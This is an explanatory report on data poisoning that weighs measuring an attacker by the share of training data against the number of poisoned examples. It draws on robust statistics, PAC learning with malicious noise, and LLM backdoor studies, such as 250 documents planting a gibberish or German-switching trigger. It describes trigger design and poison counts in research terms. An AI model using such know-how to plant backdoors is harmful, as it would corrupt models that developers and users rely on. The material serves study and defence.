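# Data poisoning measured as a share of the training data or as a number of examples

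## Share of the data and number of examples as measures of an attacker's power

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A developer trains the model on a set of examples, which may be a few thousand emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail, or billions of words from the web. Anyone who can change or add examples has a way to make the model misbehave without access to its code or its developer's computers.

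Researchers describe the strength of such an attacker by the share of the training data the attacker controls, say 1%, or by the number of examples, say 100. The two measures are interchangeable for a training set of fixed size, but as the set grows, a fixed share amounts to more examples. Most of the theory uses the share, following Peter Huber's contamination model in statistics. Experiments on large language models have more recently supported using the number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, trained on very different amounts of text.

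### A spam filter and a hidden trigger

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then classifies a new message by combining the scores of its most telling words. The researchers assumed an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail its staff receive. Their attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. These messages are correctly labelled as spam in the training set, so retraining gives the ordinary words worse scores, and the filter starts sending legitimate mail that uses them to the spam folder. With 101 attack messages added to 10,000 others, a version of the attack that used vocabulary from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify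 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would by then gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

Other attackers want damage that nobody notices. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word or a string of characters. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, the trigger was a short tag. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the tag, then several hundred random word fragments. These documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after the tag and write normally otherwise.

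Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and they measured ASR as the percentage of triggered passages that the model continued in German. They also checked that the model stayed in English without the trigger, since a backdoor that activates on ordinary inputs is easy to discover.

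### Three claims about what an attack needs

Let n be the number of training examples and k, the poison count, be the number that the attacker controls. The contamination fraction is η = k/n, and the remaining n − k examples are clean data. If the attacker adds examples instead of altering existing ones, n includes the additions. For example, adding 101 attack e-mails to 10,000 clean ones gives n = 10,101 and η ≈ 1%.

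Suppose an attack works at one size of training set, and the developer then collects a larger one. If the attack needs a constant share of the data, k must grow in proportion to n. If it needs a constant number of examples, k stays the same and η shrinks towards zero. It is also possible that k must grow, but more slowly than n, for example as the square root of n, in which case η still shrinks towards zero. The table applies each assumption to an attack that needs 100 examples out of 10,000 and shows what happens as the training set grows.

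| Training set size n | Constant share, k = 0.01n | Slower growth, k = √n | Constant number, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

An experiment in which poisoning still works with a shrinking share of the training data rules out the claim that an attacker needs a constant share. It does not establish that a constant number of examples is enough, because the required share also shrinks if the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the dataset's size.

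The answers to some theoretical questions depend on whether the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the training set or more slowly. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, treated the budget as a function of the training set's size, n, and studied when learning remains possible if the attacker knows in advance which test input to spoil. If the budget grows more slowly than n, any classification problem that is learnable without an attacker, in a standard formal sense, remains learnable with one. If the budget is a constant share of n, however small, there are simple problems on which the attacker can push the error on targeted inputs close to 100%. The result for slower-growing budgets applies to learners designed to resist poisoning and to test inputs from the same source as the clean data, so it does not show that ordinary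 training will withstand 250 poisoned documents.

Slow growth can also be hard to distinguish from no growth. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their measurements of ASR. The best formula did not contain n for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns from a large general corpus. For fine-tuning, when developers later shape the model's behaviour with a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly as log log n, which rises by only about a quarter between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the fits are better evidence of weak dependence on n than of any exact law.

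A share can also be confusing because it may be either an assumption or a finding. Theorists typically assume that the attacker controls some share η of the data and work out the damage that follows. Experimenters can instead fix the damage and look for the smallest number of examples k that causes it. A theorem about an attacker with 1% of the data therefore doesn't show that the attacker needs 1%. The same is true of experiments that set the share beforehand. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus in 2024, and their success leaves open whether a much smaller share would have been enough.

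### The arithmetic of a large corpus

One per cent of 10,000 e-mails is 100 messages, which a single person could send. At that scale, measuring the attacker's power as a share of the data or as a number of examples hardly affects how worried the organisation should be.

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of that corpus would have to place 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The 250 documents that proved sufficient contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus, which is about 600 times less than the 0.1% share.

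The gap between the two measures widens as models grow. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so larger models saw proportionally more data. For their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, 0.1% of the corpus would be roughly 7,100 documents. An attacker who needs a constant share would have to plant more than twenty times as many documents at 13 billion parameters, so the volume of clean data would give the developer some protection. If the attacker needs a constant number, the extra data gives no such protection, and a larger corpus probably offers more places to plant the same 250 documents. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, compared 250 documents with "millions", which would be about 1% or more of the 13-billion-parameter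 model's training data.

Both measures also depend on what one counts as an example. In the SpamBayes experiments, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the messages. In the Usenet version, they were so long that they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so the attacker controlled about 86% of the training data measured in tokens. A count of examples has the same problem because, as Anthropic observes, an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into a corpus can make the page longer. Comparisons between studies need a common unit, and a result stated in documents should include their length.

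### Aggregate harm and targeted harm

Whether the share or the number matters may depend on the attacker's goal. One possible goal is aggregate harm, which is damage to a model's average performance on ordinary inputs. Flooding SpamBayes with dictionary words causes this kind of harm because it spoils the filter for nearly everyone's mail. Researchers measure aggregate harm by testing the model on clean inputs. For instance, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) replaced a set share of the training tokens with material such as gibberish and recorded how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text.

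Targeted harm means wrong outputs on inputs the attacker has chosen, while average performance stays intact. Nelson and colleagues also tested this, using the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the spam folder and so sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, adding 300 attack e-mails to an inbox of 5,000 still changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business that feeds fake likes and comments to a social network to push its content towards particular users. A backdoor is also targeted harm, in which the trigger marks the chosen inputs.

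The distinction is standard, although the names vary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model on all inputs, and separates it from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect a small set of inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls the first kind "untargeted". The distinction matters to defenders because a developer who monitors a model's ordinary accuracy will usually notice aggregate harm but may miss a targeted attack entirely.

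Targeted harm, like aggregate harm, can depend on the share of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. Chornomaz and colleagues studied an attacker who sees the test input before poisoning the data, where that input comes from the same distribution as the clean examples. They proved that even the best possible learner suffers an extra error that grows as √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, where η is the poisoned share and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a set of rules the learner has to choose from. Earlier work on targeted attacks had found growth proportional to dη in the easier case where some rule in the set fits the clean data perfectly. Similarly, NIST notes that an attack on a whole subpopulation, such as all inputs with certain features in common, requires a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group.

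Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples is the right measure of an attacker's power depends on the harm. Choosing between them requires considering how many clean examples affect the model's behavior on the targeted inputs, and whether the attacker targets a few inputs or all of them.

### Why experiments must vary n and k independently

Many poisoning experiments cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, k, or on their share of the training data, η. They keep the size of the training set, n, fixed while varying k, so doubling the number of poisoned examples also doubles their share. For example, the SpamBayes result on 10,000 messages does not show on its own whether the filter failed because 101 messages were poisoned or because 1% were. The pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation because, as Souly and colleagues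 point out, it trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

The remedy is to vary n and k independently. Take again an attack that succeeds with 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000, and suppose that it fails with 50. The experimenter repeats it with a training set of 1,000,000, trying 100, 1,000 and 10,000 poisoned examples. If 100 are still enough, success depends on the number of poisoned examples. If only 10,000 works, it depends on their share. If the attack starts to succeed at around 1,000, that suggests the number needed grows with the square root of n. With results from more runs, one can plot ASR against k, with a separate curve for each n. Curves that coincide indicate that the attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, while curves that coincide only when plotted against k/n indicate that it needs a constant share.

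Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with a range of poison counts at each size. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs.

Training runs of the same length can still separate the effects of k and η if the models are tested partway through. The German-switching pretraining runs all used the same amount of data, so their final results alone could not separate the two. But Souly and colleagues also compared the runs at the point when each model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. By then, models with a lower poisoning rate had trained on more clean text, so η varied while k stayed the same.

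The main pretraining experiments used larger corpora for larger models, so n and model size increased together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. A constant k across that series could therefore reflect two effects that cancel, with more clean data making the attack harder and a larger model making it easier. Souly and colleagues also trained models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half or double the usual amount of text. These runs test the effect of n more directly because model size stays fixed.

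## Huber's contamination model and the breakdown point

Measuring bad data as a share is older than data poisoning. The practice comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. Its founders were thinking of faulty instruments and copying mistakes, with no attacker in view. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber gave the field its standard model, in which observations come from the mixture

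(1 − η)F + ηH.

In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from a distribution F with probability 1 − η and from a distribution H with probability η, and the observations are not labelled by source. F is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about, such as a normal distribution with an unknown centre, and H can be any distribution. The statistician wants an estimate of F's centre that is reasonably accurate whatever H is.

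### Tukey's contaminated samples

Huber built on a 1960 survey by John Tukey, who had shown how little contamination can make a standard method worse than an alternative. Tukey mixed normal data with a small share of observations from a second normal distribution, which had the same centre and three times the standard deviation. He then compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance from the centre). For exactly normal data the standard deviation is better, because it needs only 88 observations to match the precision of the mean deviation with 100. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that 0.18% contamination is enough to make the mean deviation better. That is 18 observations in 10,000, none of them extreme. The result surprised most statisticians at the time, according to Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency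 of Gini's Mean Difference*.

The ordinary mean's efficiency also drops in Tukey's mixture, to about 70% at 10% contamination, which is below the median's. A mean that leaves out the most extreme 6% of values at each end stays above 95% efficiency across the range Tukey considered.

*John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) quotes Tukey's remark that "The problem is a large sample problem." In a small sample, chance variation hides the effect of a few bad values. As the sample grows, chance variation shrinks, but a constant share of bad values does the same damage and eventually accounts for most of the error.

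### Why statisticians counted errors as a share

The errors that worried these statisticians occur at a fairly steady rate. A clerk who misplaces one decimal point in every hundred entries will misplace about a hundred in ten thousand. Hampel collected estimates of such rates. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% that were certainly wrong and another 2% that probably were. He concluded that 5–10% wrong values were typical. Errors of this kind make k grow in proportion to n without anyone intending it, so η is the natural quantity to hold fixed.

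A share also suited the mathematics. Robust statisticians treat an estimator as a function of a distribution. The median, for example, is the point with half the probability on each side, whether the distribution describes nine readings or an infinite population. Sample size does not appear in such calculations, so bad data can enter only as a share of the total probability.

Hampel's influence function, another basic tool of robust statistics, also treats contamination as a share of the data. It adds a tiny share of data at some value x to the distribution F and measures how far the estimate moves per unit of share added. For the mean, this rate is the distance between x and the mean of F, which has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), it is about 1.25, however extreme x is.

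### The largest bias of the median

How far can contamination move the median? Suppose F is standard normal, so the correct answer is 0. The worst H puts all its probability on one side, say far to the right. The median of the mixture is then the point b that has half of the total probability to its left. Only data from F lie there, so

(1 − η)Φ(b) = 1/2,

where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal observation falls below b. Solving for b gives the largest possible bias:

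b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))).

This is about 0.066 standard deviations at η = 5% and 0.14 at η = 10%. For small η it is close to 1.25η, in line with the influence function. It grows without limit as η approaches 50%.

No other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, credit Huber's 1964 paper with this result, and Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, proves a version of it for estimators that move with the data when every observation shifts by the same amount. The limit arises because, at η = 5%, two normal distributions centred at −0.066 and +0.066 can each be mixed with a contaminating distribution so that the two mixtures are identical. Data from the common mixture contain no information about which centre is the true one, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases,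 even with unlimited data.

The bias formula does not contain n, so a larger sample does not reduce the bias if η stays the same. A larger sample does reduce the median's sampling error, the chance variation it would show with clean data, which is about 1.25/√n. The table below compares the two errors under the three assumptions from the start of the report about how an attacker's budget grows. All errors are in standard deviations of the clean data.

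| Training set size n | Sampling error | Largest bias, k = 0.01n | Largest bias, k = √n | Largest bias, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

With 10,000 observations, the three attackers are equally harmful. With 100 million, an attacker who holds 1% of the data causes an error 100 times the sampling error, while 100 bad observations cause an error one hundredth of it. The dividing line is k = √n bad observations, where the bias and the sampling error shrink at the same rate. When the median is used to estimate a centre, collecting more clean data is therefore an effective defence against any fixed number of bad observations.

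The median is less precise than the mean on clean data, and Huber also looked for an estimator that loses less precision. If the contamination is symmetric, so that it adds noise without biasing the estimate, the best estimator in a broad class behaves like the mean for observations near the centre and caps the influence of those further out. At η = 5%, the cap begins about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre.

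### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, whereas the bias formula describes gradual damage. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. In the finite version, someone replaces k of the n values in a sample with any numbers they choose. The breakdown point is the smallest k for which the resulting change in the estimate has no upper bound, divided by n.

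Take nine readings of the same quantity:

9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4

Both the mean and the median are 10.0. Suppose someone misplaces a decimal point and records 9.6 as 96. The mean jumps to 19.6, far from all nine readings, while the median moves to 10.1. If the false entry were 960,000, the mean would exceed 100,000 and the median would still be 10.1. No change to a single reading can move the median outside the range from 9.9 to 10.1. Researchers later developed certificates for classifiers that give the same kind of guarantee.

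Four false readings can raise the median to at most 10.4, the highest of the true values. Five can move it to any value, because the middle value is then false. The median's breakdown point is therefore 5/9 in this sample, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows. In large samples, no estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a higher breakdown point. The mean's breakdown point is 1/9 here and 1/n in general. Loh and some other authors instead report the largest share of false readings an estimator can withstand, which is 4/9 for the median and 0 for the mean.

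Discarding suspicious values before taking the mean may not remove the outliers. A common rule rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the false reading of 96 inflates the standard deviation to about 28.7 and pulls the mean towards itself, so it lies only about 2.7 standard deviations away and is kept. Even a reading of 960,000 would be kept, since no value in a sample of nine can be more than 2.67 standard deviations from the mean. Loh notes that outliers can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to begin with, and that several of them can hide one another.

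A famous real data set has a milder form of the problem. It records how much more sleep ten patients gained from one drug than from another, and textbooks had long used it as an example of normally distributed data. Hampel pointed out that one value, 4.6 hours, is well above the other nine, which range from 0 to 2.4. The mean difference is 1.58 hours and the median is 1.30. Every robust estimate he tried fell between 1.24 and 1.40.

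An attacker can shift the mean of a sample by any amount with one false value, however large the sample is. Robust statisticians knew about this attack, which needs only a constant number of examples, decades before anyone poisoned a language model. If there is more clean data, the attacker only has to choose a more extreme value. To move the average of n readings by 10, a single reading must be wrong by 10n, which is 10 million for a sample of a million.

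The attack works only if the values have no limit. If the recording system accepts only numbers between 0 and 100, k false readings can move the mean by at most 100k/n, or 100η, so the share matters again. Whether a constant number of bad examples is enough can therefore depend on the estimator and how much a single example can influence it, as well as on the amount of clean data.

An estimator should be judged on more than its breakdown point, which marks when an estimate becomes useless but doesn't measure the error before that. Huber thought it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use a procedure with one below 5% without thinking about it. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 10% of values falls between these, with a breakdown point of 10%.

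### Random contamination and an adversary who sees the data

In Huber's model, H does not depend on the sample, and chance determines which observations are bad. An attacker may know more than this model allows. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) define a stronger adversary who inspects the whole clean sample and replaces a share η of it with arbitrary points. They prove that this adversary can reproduce the effect of any contamination fixed in advance.

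The stronger adversary can bias the median more than Huber's model allows. To push the median to the right, this adversary deletes observations from the left half of the sample and puts the replacements far to the right. In a large standard normal sample, the median moves to the point b where Φ(b) = 1/2 + η. This shift is 0.126 at η = 5% and 0.253 at η = 10%, nearly twice the bias in Huber's model.

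Most of this gain comes from deleting clean data. An attacker who sees the sample but can only add to it, up to a share η of the total, can move the median of a large sample no further than in Huber's model. Someone who plants web pages for a crawler to collect is in this weaker position. With or without deletion, the bias is roughly proportional to η and does not shrink as n grows. Learning theory has a related model called malicious noise. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) defines it as a model in which the bad examples are selected at random and an adversary who knows the learner's current state decides what they contain.

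An attacker hardly needs the strong adversary's knowledge of the sample to corrupt the mean, since a single sufficiently extreme value ruins it. That knowledge is more useful against estimators designed to screen out bad data, because the attacker can place the false points where the screening will miss them.

### What changes in high dimension

In many applications each observation is a list of d numbers rather than a single number, and the task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points in d dimensions. The simplest robust method takes the median of each coordinate separately. An attacker can bias every coordinate by about 1.25η standard deviations at once, using points that are far out in all of them. The distance between the estimate and the true centre is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or about 1.25η√d. With η = 1% and d = 10,000, an error of 0.013 standard deviations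 in each coordinate puts the whole estimate about 1.3 standard deviations from the true centre.

Discarding distant points does not solve the problem either. In d dimensions, a typical point from a standard normal distribution lies about √d from the centre, which is 100 when d = 10,000. The attacker can put all the false points together at that same distance, where none looks unusually far away. If they make up 1% of the data, they move the mean by 1% of 100, or one standard deviation. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, is easy to compute. However, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that its error can also grow as η√d.

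Tukey had proposed a version of the median that avoids this loss. The depth of a candidate centre is the smallest number of data points that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the candidate with the greatest depth. For normal data with equal, known variance in every direction, its error is of order η + √(d/n). The first term does not depend on d, and the second is the ordinary sampling error. However, the time needed to compute the Tukey median grows roughly as n to the power d − 1, according to Loh. For decades, statisticians had no estimator that was both practical to compute and robust in high dimension.

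Two groups independently found a solution in 2016. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the fact that false points that move the mean must also increase the variance in the direction they move it. To shift the mean by δ, a share η of the data must lie about δ/η away on average, which adds about δ²/η to the variance in that direction. In the example above, the false points add roughly 100 to a variance that should be 1. Their algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance. If the variance there is too high, the algorithm removes or down-weights the points responsible and repeats the search. Otherwise it returns the mean of what remains.

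The same calculation explains the method's accuracy. An adversary can change the variance of clean data by about η log(1/η) just by deleting points, so the algorithm cannot treat excesses of that size as suspicious. Setting δ²/η equal to η log(1/η) gives δ = η√log(1/η), which does not depend on the dimension. This is the order of the algorithm's error when the clean data are normal with known, equal variance in every direction. At η = 1% and d = 10,000, it is about 0.02, while η√d is 1, although both formulas leave out constant factors.

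The algorithm by Lai and colleagues first limits the effect of distant points, then splits the space in two according to variance. It uses the ordinary mean in the half with the lower variance, where the false points cannot have moved the mean far. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For normal data with equal variance in every direction, the error is of order η√log d. The logarithm matters because √log d is about 3 when d = 10,000, while √d is 100. Their program handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

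Both guarantees require assumptions about the clean data, because without them an algorithm cannot distinguish a false cluster from a genuine one. Later work weakened these assumptions, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) developed practical versions of the algorithms. The error still depends on the contaminated share, η. Lai and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error below order η for normal data, whatever the sample size. Loh's 2025 notes still give η√log(1/η) as the error of the variance-based method, and a 2017 result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart offers evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor against the strong adversary.

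In high dimensions, a given share of bad data does more damage to a naive estimator, but a constant number of bad points still can't outweigh sampling error once the sample is large enough. With k bad points among n in d dimensions, the coordinate-by-coordinate median has a sampling error of about 1.25√(d/n), and its largest bias under Huber's model is about 1.25k√d/n. Both contain the factor √d, so k must still reach about √n before the bias exceeds the sampling error. If an estimator's bias is only of order η, the share of bad data, the attacker needs more bad points, about √(dn).

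## Malicious noise in learning theory

Robust statistics mostly deals with estimating quantities such as an average, whereas a spam filter must learn a rule that sorts messages into two classes. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a framework for learning such rules, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and a year later he added an adversary who tampers with the examples. Later work on his model established exactly what share of bad examples a learner can tolerate.

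### Learning from clean examples

In PAC learning, an unknown rule from a known class gives every possible input its correct label, and an unknown distribution D determines how often each input occurs. The learner is an algorithm that receives correctly labelled examples from D and returns a rule of its own, the hypothesis. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new input from D. For every rule in the class and every D, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis with error at most ε. The δ is needed because a sample may be unrepresentative through bad luck, and the ε because it may lack some rare inputs (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

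Suppose a filter describes each message by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the sender is in the address book, and legitimate messages are exactly those that meet some list of conditions on these features. The true rule may require each feature to be present or absent, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) candidate rules. A rule with an error of 5% or more fits 520 random examples with probability at most 0.95⁵²⁰, which is about 3 in a trillion. Summed over all the candidates, the chance that any such rule fits is below 1%. The learner can therefore return any rule that fits the 520 examples.

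The learner can easily find one by starting with all 40 possible conditions, two for each feature, and deleting every condition that some legitimate message violates. The remaining conditions form the hypothesis.

A single false example can ruin this method. The attacker submits one message, labelled legitimate, that violates every condition of the true rule, and the learner deletes all of those conditions. If the clean examples have already removed the irrelevant conditions, no conditions remain and the filter accepts every message. This can happen however much clean data there is, just as one extreme value can ruin the mean of any number of values.

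One repair is to delete a condition only if more than a certain share of the legitimate messages violate it. The attacker then has to control a share of the data to get a condition deleted. But the learner may now keep up to 20 conditions that do not belong in the rule, and each can reject a little legitimate mail. To keep the total share rejected below ε, the threshold can be no more than about ε/20.

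### An adversary who chooses the bad examples

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, extended his algorithms for rules of this kind to provably tolerate some rate of error in the examples. In his model, now called malicious noise, each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary replaces it with any input and any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution D and the current state of the learner. The model is like Huber's mixture, except that the contaminating distribution can change from one example to the next.

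As in learning without noise, the learner's hypothesis must have error at most ε on clean inputs from D. Predicting what the adversary will submit does not count toward this goal.

Valiant suspected that learning under such errors "is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li confirmed this and worked out how low the rates must be in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993. They had in mind faulty hardware and transmission lines as well as adversaries. Such faults may be rare, but they can corrupt the data in unpredictable ways. PAC learning assumes nothing about the distribution D, and Kearns and Li saw no good reason to make assumptions about the errors either.

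*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes malicious noise from poisoning in a narrower sense, in which the attacker has a fixed budget and chooses which examples to alter. Under malicious noise, the adversary can act only on randomly selected examples, so the poison count k varies around ηn. With n = 10,000 and η = 1%, k will usually be between 80 and 120. As n grows, k/n approaches η, so the distinction matters little for the size of the attack. Whether the adversary can choose which clean examples are lost matters more.

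### Why η must stay below ε/(1+ε)

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1+ε) or more. They used the method of induced distributions, which is to find two situations that call for different answers and let the adversary make the data from both look the same. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that needs only two inputs.

Let u be a common kind of message and v a rare kind, such as invoices from one small supplier. The clean distribution produces u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. Two candidate rules, A and B, both count u as legitimate, but A counts v as legitimate and B counts it as spam. A hypothesis that is wrong about v has error ε, which narrowly misses the requirement that the learner's error be below ε.

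Whenever chance allows it, the adversary submits v with the wrong label. The learner then sees examples at the following rates.

| Example | Rate if rule A is true | Rate if rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| u, legitimate | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| v, legitimate | (1 − η)ε | η |
| v, spam | η | (1 − η)ε |

The two columns are identical when

(1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 5%, this gives η = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Out of 10,000 examples, about 9,048 will show u, 476 will show v as legitimate and 476 will show v as spam, whichever rule is true, so the data don't favour either rule. A learner that usually picks rule A when A is true will pick it just as often when B is true, and will then be wrong. A million examples would include about 47,600 of each kind of v and still wouldn't help the learner tell which rule is true. An adversary with a share larger than 4.8% can lower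 the rate to 4.8% by submitting clean examples some of the time.

The same idea set the limit for the median, where two contaminated normal distributions with different centres could produce identical data. Kearns and Li's original proof uses four inputs instead of two, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately, but it gives the same limit. Solving the formula for the error shows that an adversary with share η can force an error of η/(1 − η). For a share of 1%, this is about 1.01%.

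The adversary's power comes from choosing the input as well as the label. If it could only change the labels of messages as they arrived, again with probability 4.8% for each, about 500 of 10,000 messages would be of type v and only about 24 of those would have the wrong label, so a majority vote would give the correct one. Diochnos shows that with enough data a learner can tolerate this kind of label noise at any rate below 50%, though more noise requires a larger sample. For random label flips, the standard bound on sample size is 100 times as large at a noise rate of 45% as at a rate near zero.

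A malicious adversary can instead use its whole 4.8% on an input v that makes up only 5% of the clean data. It needs one false example of v for every clean one. The share in the theorem therefore comes from comparing the number of false examples of v with the number of clean ones, and both grow in proportion to n when ε and η are fixed.

### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

The limit is exact, because a learner can reach it by returning the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples. In a large sample, the true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the examples, since it fits all the clean ones. A hypothesis with error e disagrees with at least a share (1 − η)e of the sample, even if it fits every example the adversary submitted. The learner will return such a hypothesis only if (1 − η)e is at most η, which means that e is at most η/(1 − η), the same error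 the adversary can force.

In a sample of realistic size, these shares vary by chance, so the learner needs a margin between them. Kearns and Li showed that the margin is large enough when η < ε/4. For ε = 5%, the true rule will then disagree with at most about 1.25% of the examples on average, while any rule with an error of 5% or more will disagree with at least 4.9%. The number of examples needed to tell them apart is of order 1/ε times the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, as with clean data. Kearns and Li also pointed out that their approach works against an adversary who alters a fixed fraction of the sample after seeing all of it.

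A learner needs much more data as the share of bad examples, η, gets closer to the limit ε/(1+ε), and no amount of data changes the limit. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that a learner needs about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between η and the limit, and d is the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is 20 for the filter above. With ε = 5%, the formula gives about 3,500 examples at η = 4% and about 163,000 at η = 4.7%.

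### Hypotheses that toss a coin

Some accounts give the limit as 2ε/(1+2ε), which is about 9.1% for ε = 5%. This figure is also correct, but it applies to hypotheses that may answer at random. In the example with two inputs, a hypothesis could accept v half the time. It would then be wrong about half of all such messages whichever rule was true, and its error would be ε/2. To force an error of ε, the adversary has to start from an input v with probability 2ε. The condition for identical data becomes

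(1 − η)2ε = η, or η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

A randomised hypothesis has to toss the coin again for every message. If the learner tosses it once and then commits to an answer, the hypothesis has the full error in half of all cases, and a PAC learner is not allowed to fail that often. Kearns and Li remarked that all their results would carry over to randomised hypotheses, but they were mistaken about the limit of ε/(1+ε).

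Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that an adversary can force an error of ½·η/(1 − η) on any learner that uses a randomised hypothesis, half the figure for a fixed one. They could match the lower figure only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a reasonable sample, their error was 6/7 of η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a learner that comes within any chosen margin of ½·η/(1 − η), using a number of examples proportional to d divided by the square of that margin. The learner has no way to identify the false examples, so it searches for a randomised hypothesis that has low error for every candidate function that might have labelled the clean ones.

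Blanc also found that randomness is needed only because of inputs that occur often, like v in the proof. If every input has low probability, a fixed hypothesis can do about as well as a randomised one. Either way, the forced error is roughly proportional to η and does not depend on n.

### Rules that a computer can find in reasonable time

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can mean checking billions of candidates, and each extra feature in the example triples their number. Much of Kearns and Li's paper is about what malicious noise can be tolerated by efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size.

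For some classes of rules, an efficient learner can tolerate a malicious rate within a constant factor of the best possible. One such class is the rules that depend only on how many of the 20 features are present. The learner sorts the examples into 21 groups by that number and gives each group its majority label. Kearns and Li showed that this method tolerates a malicious rate of ε/8.

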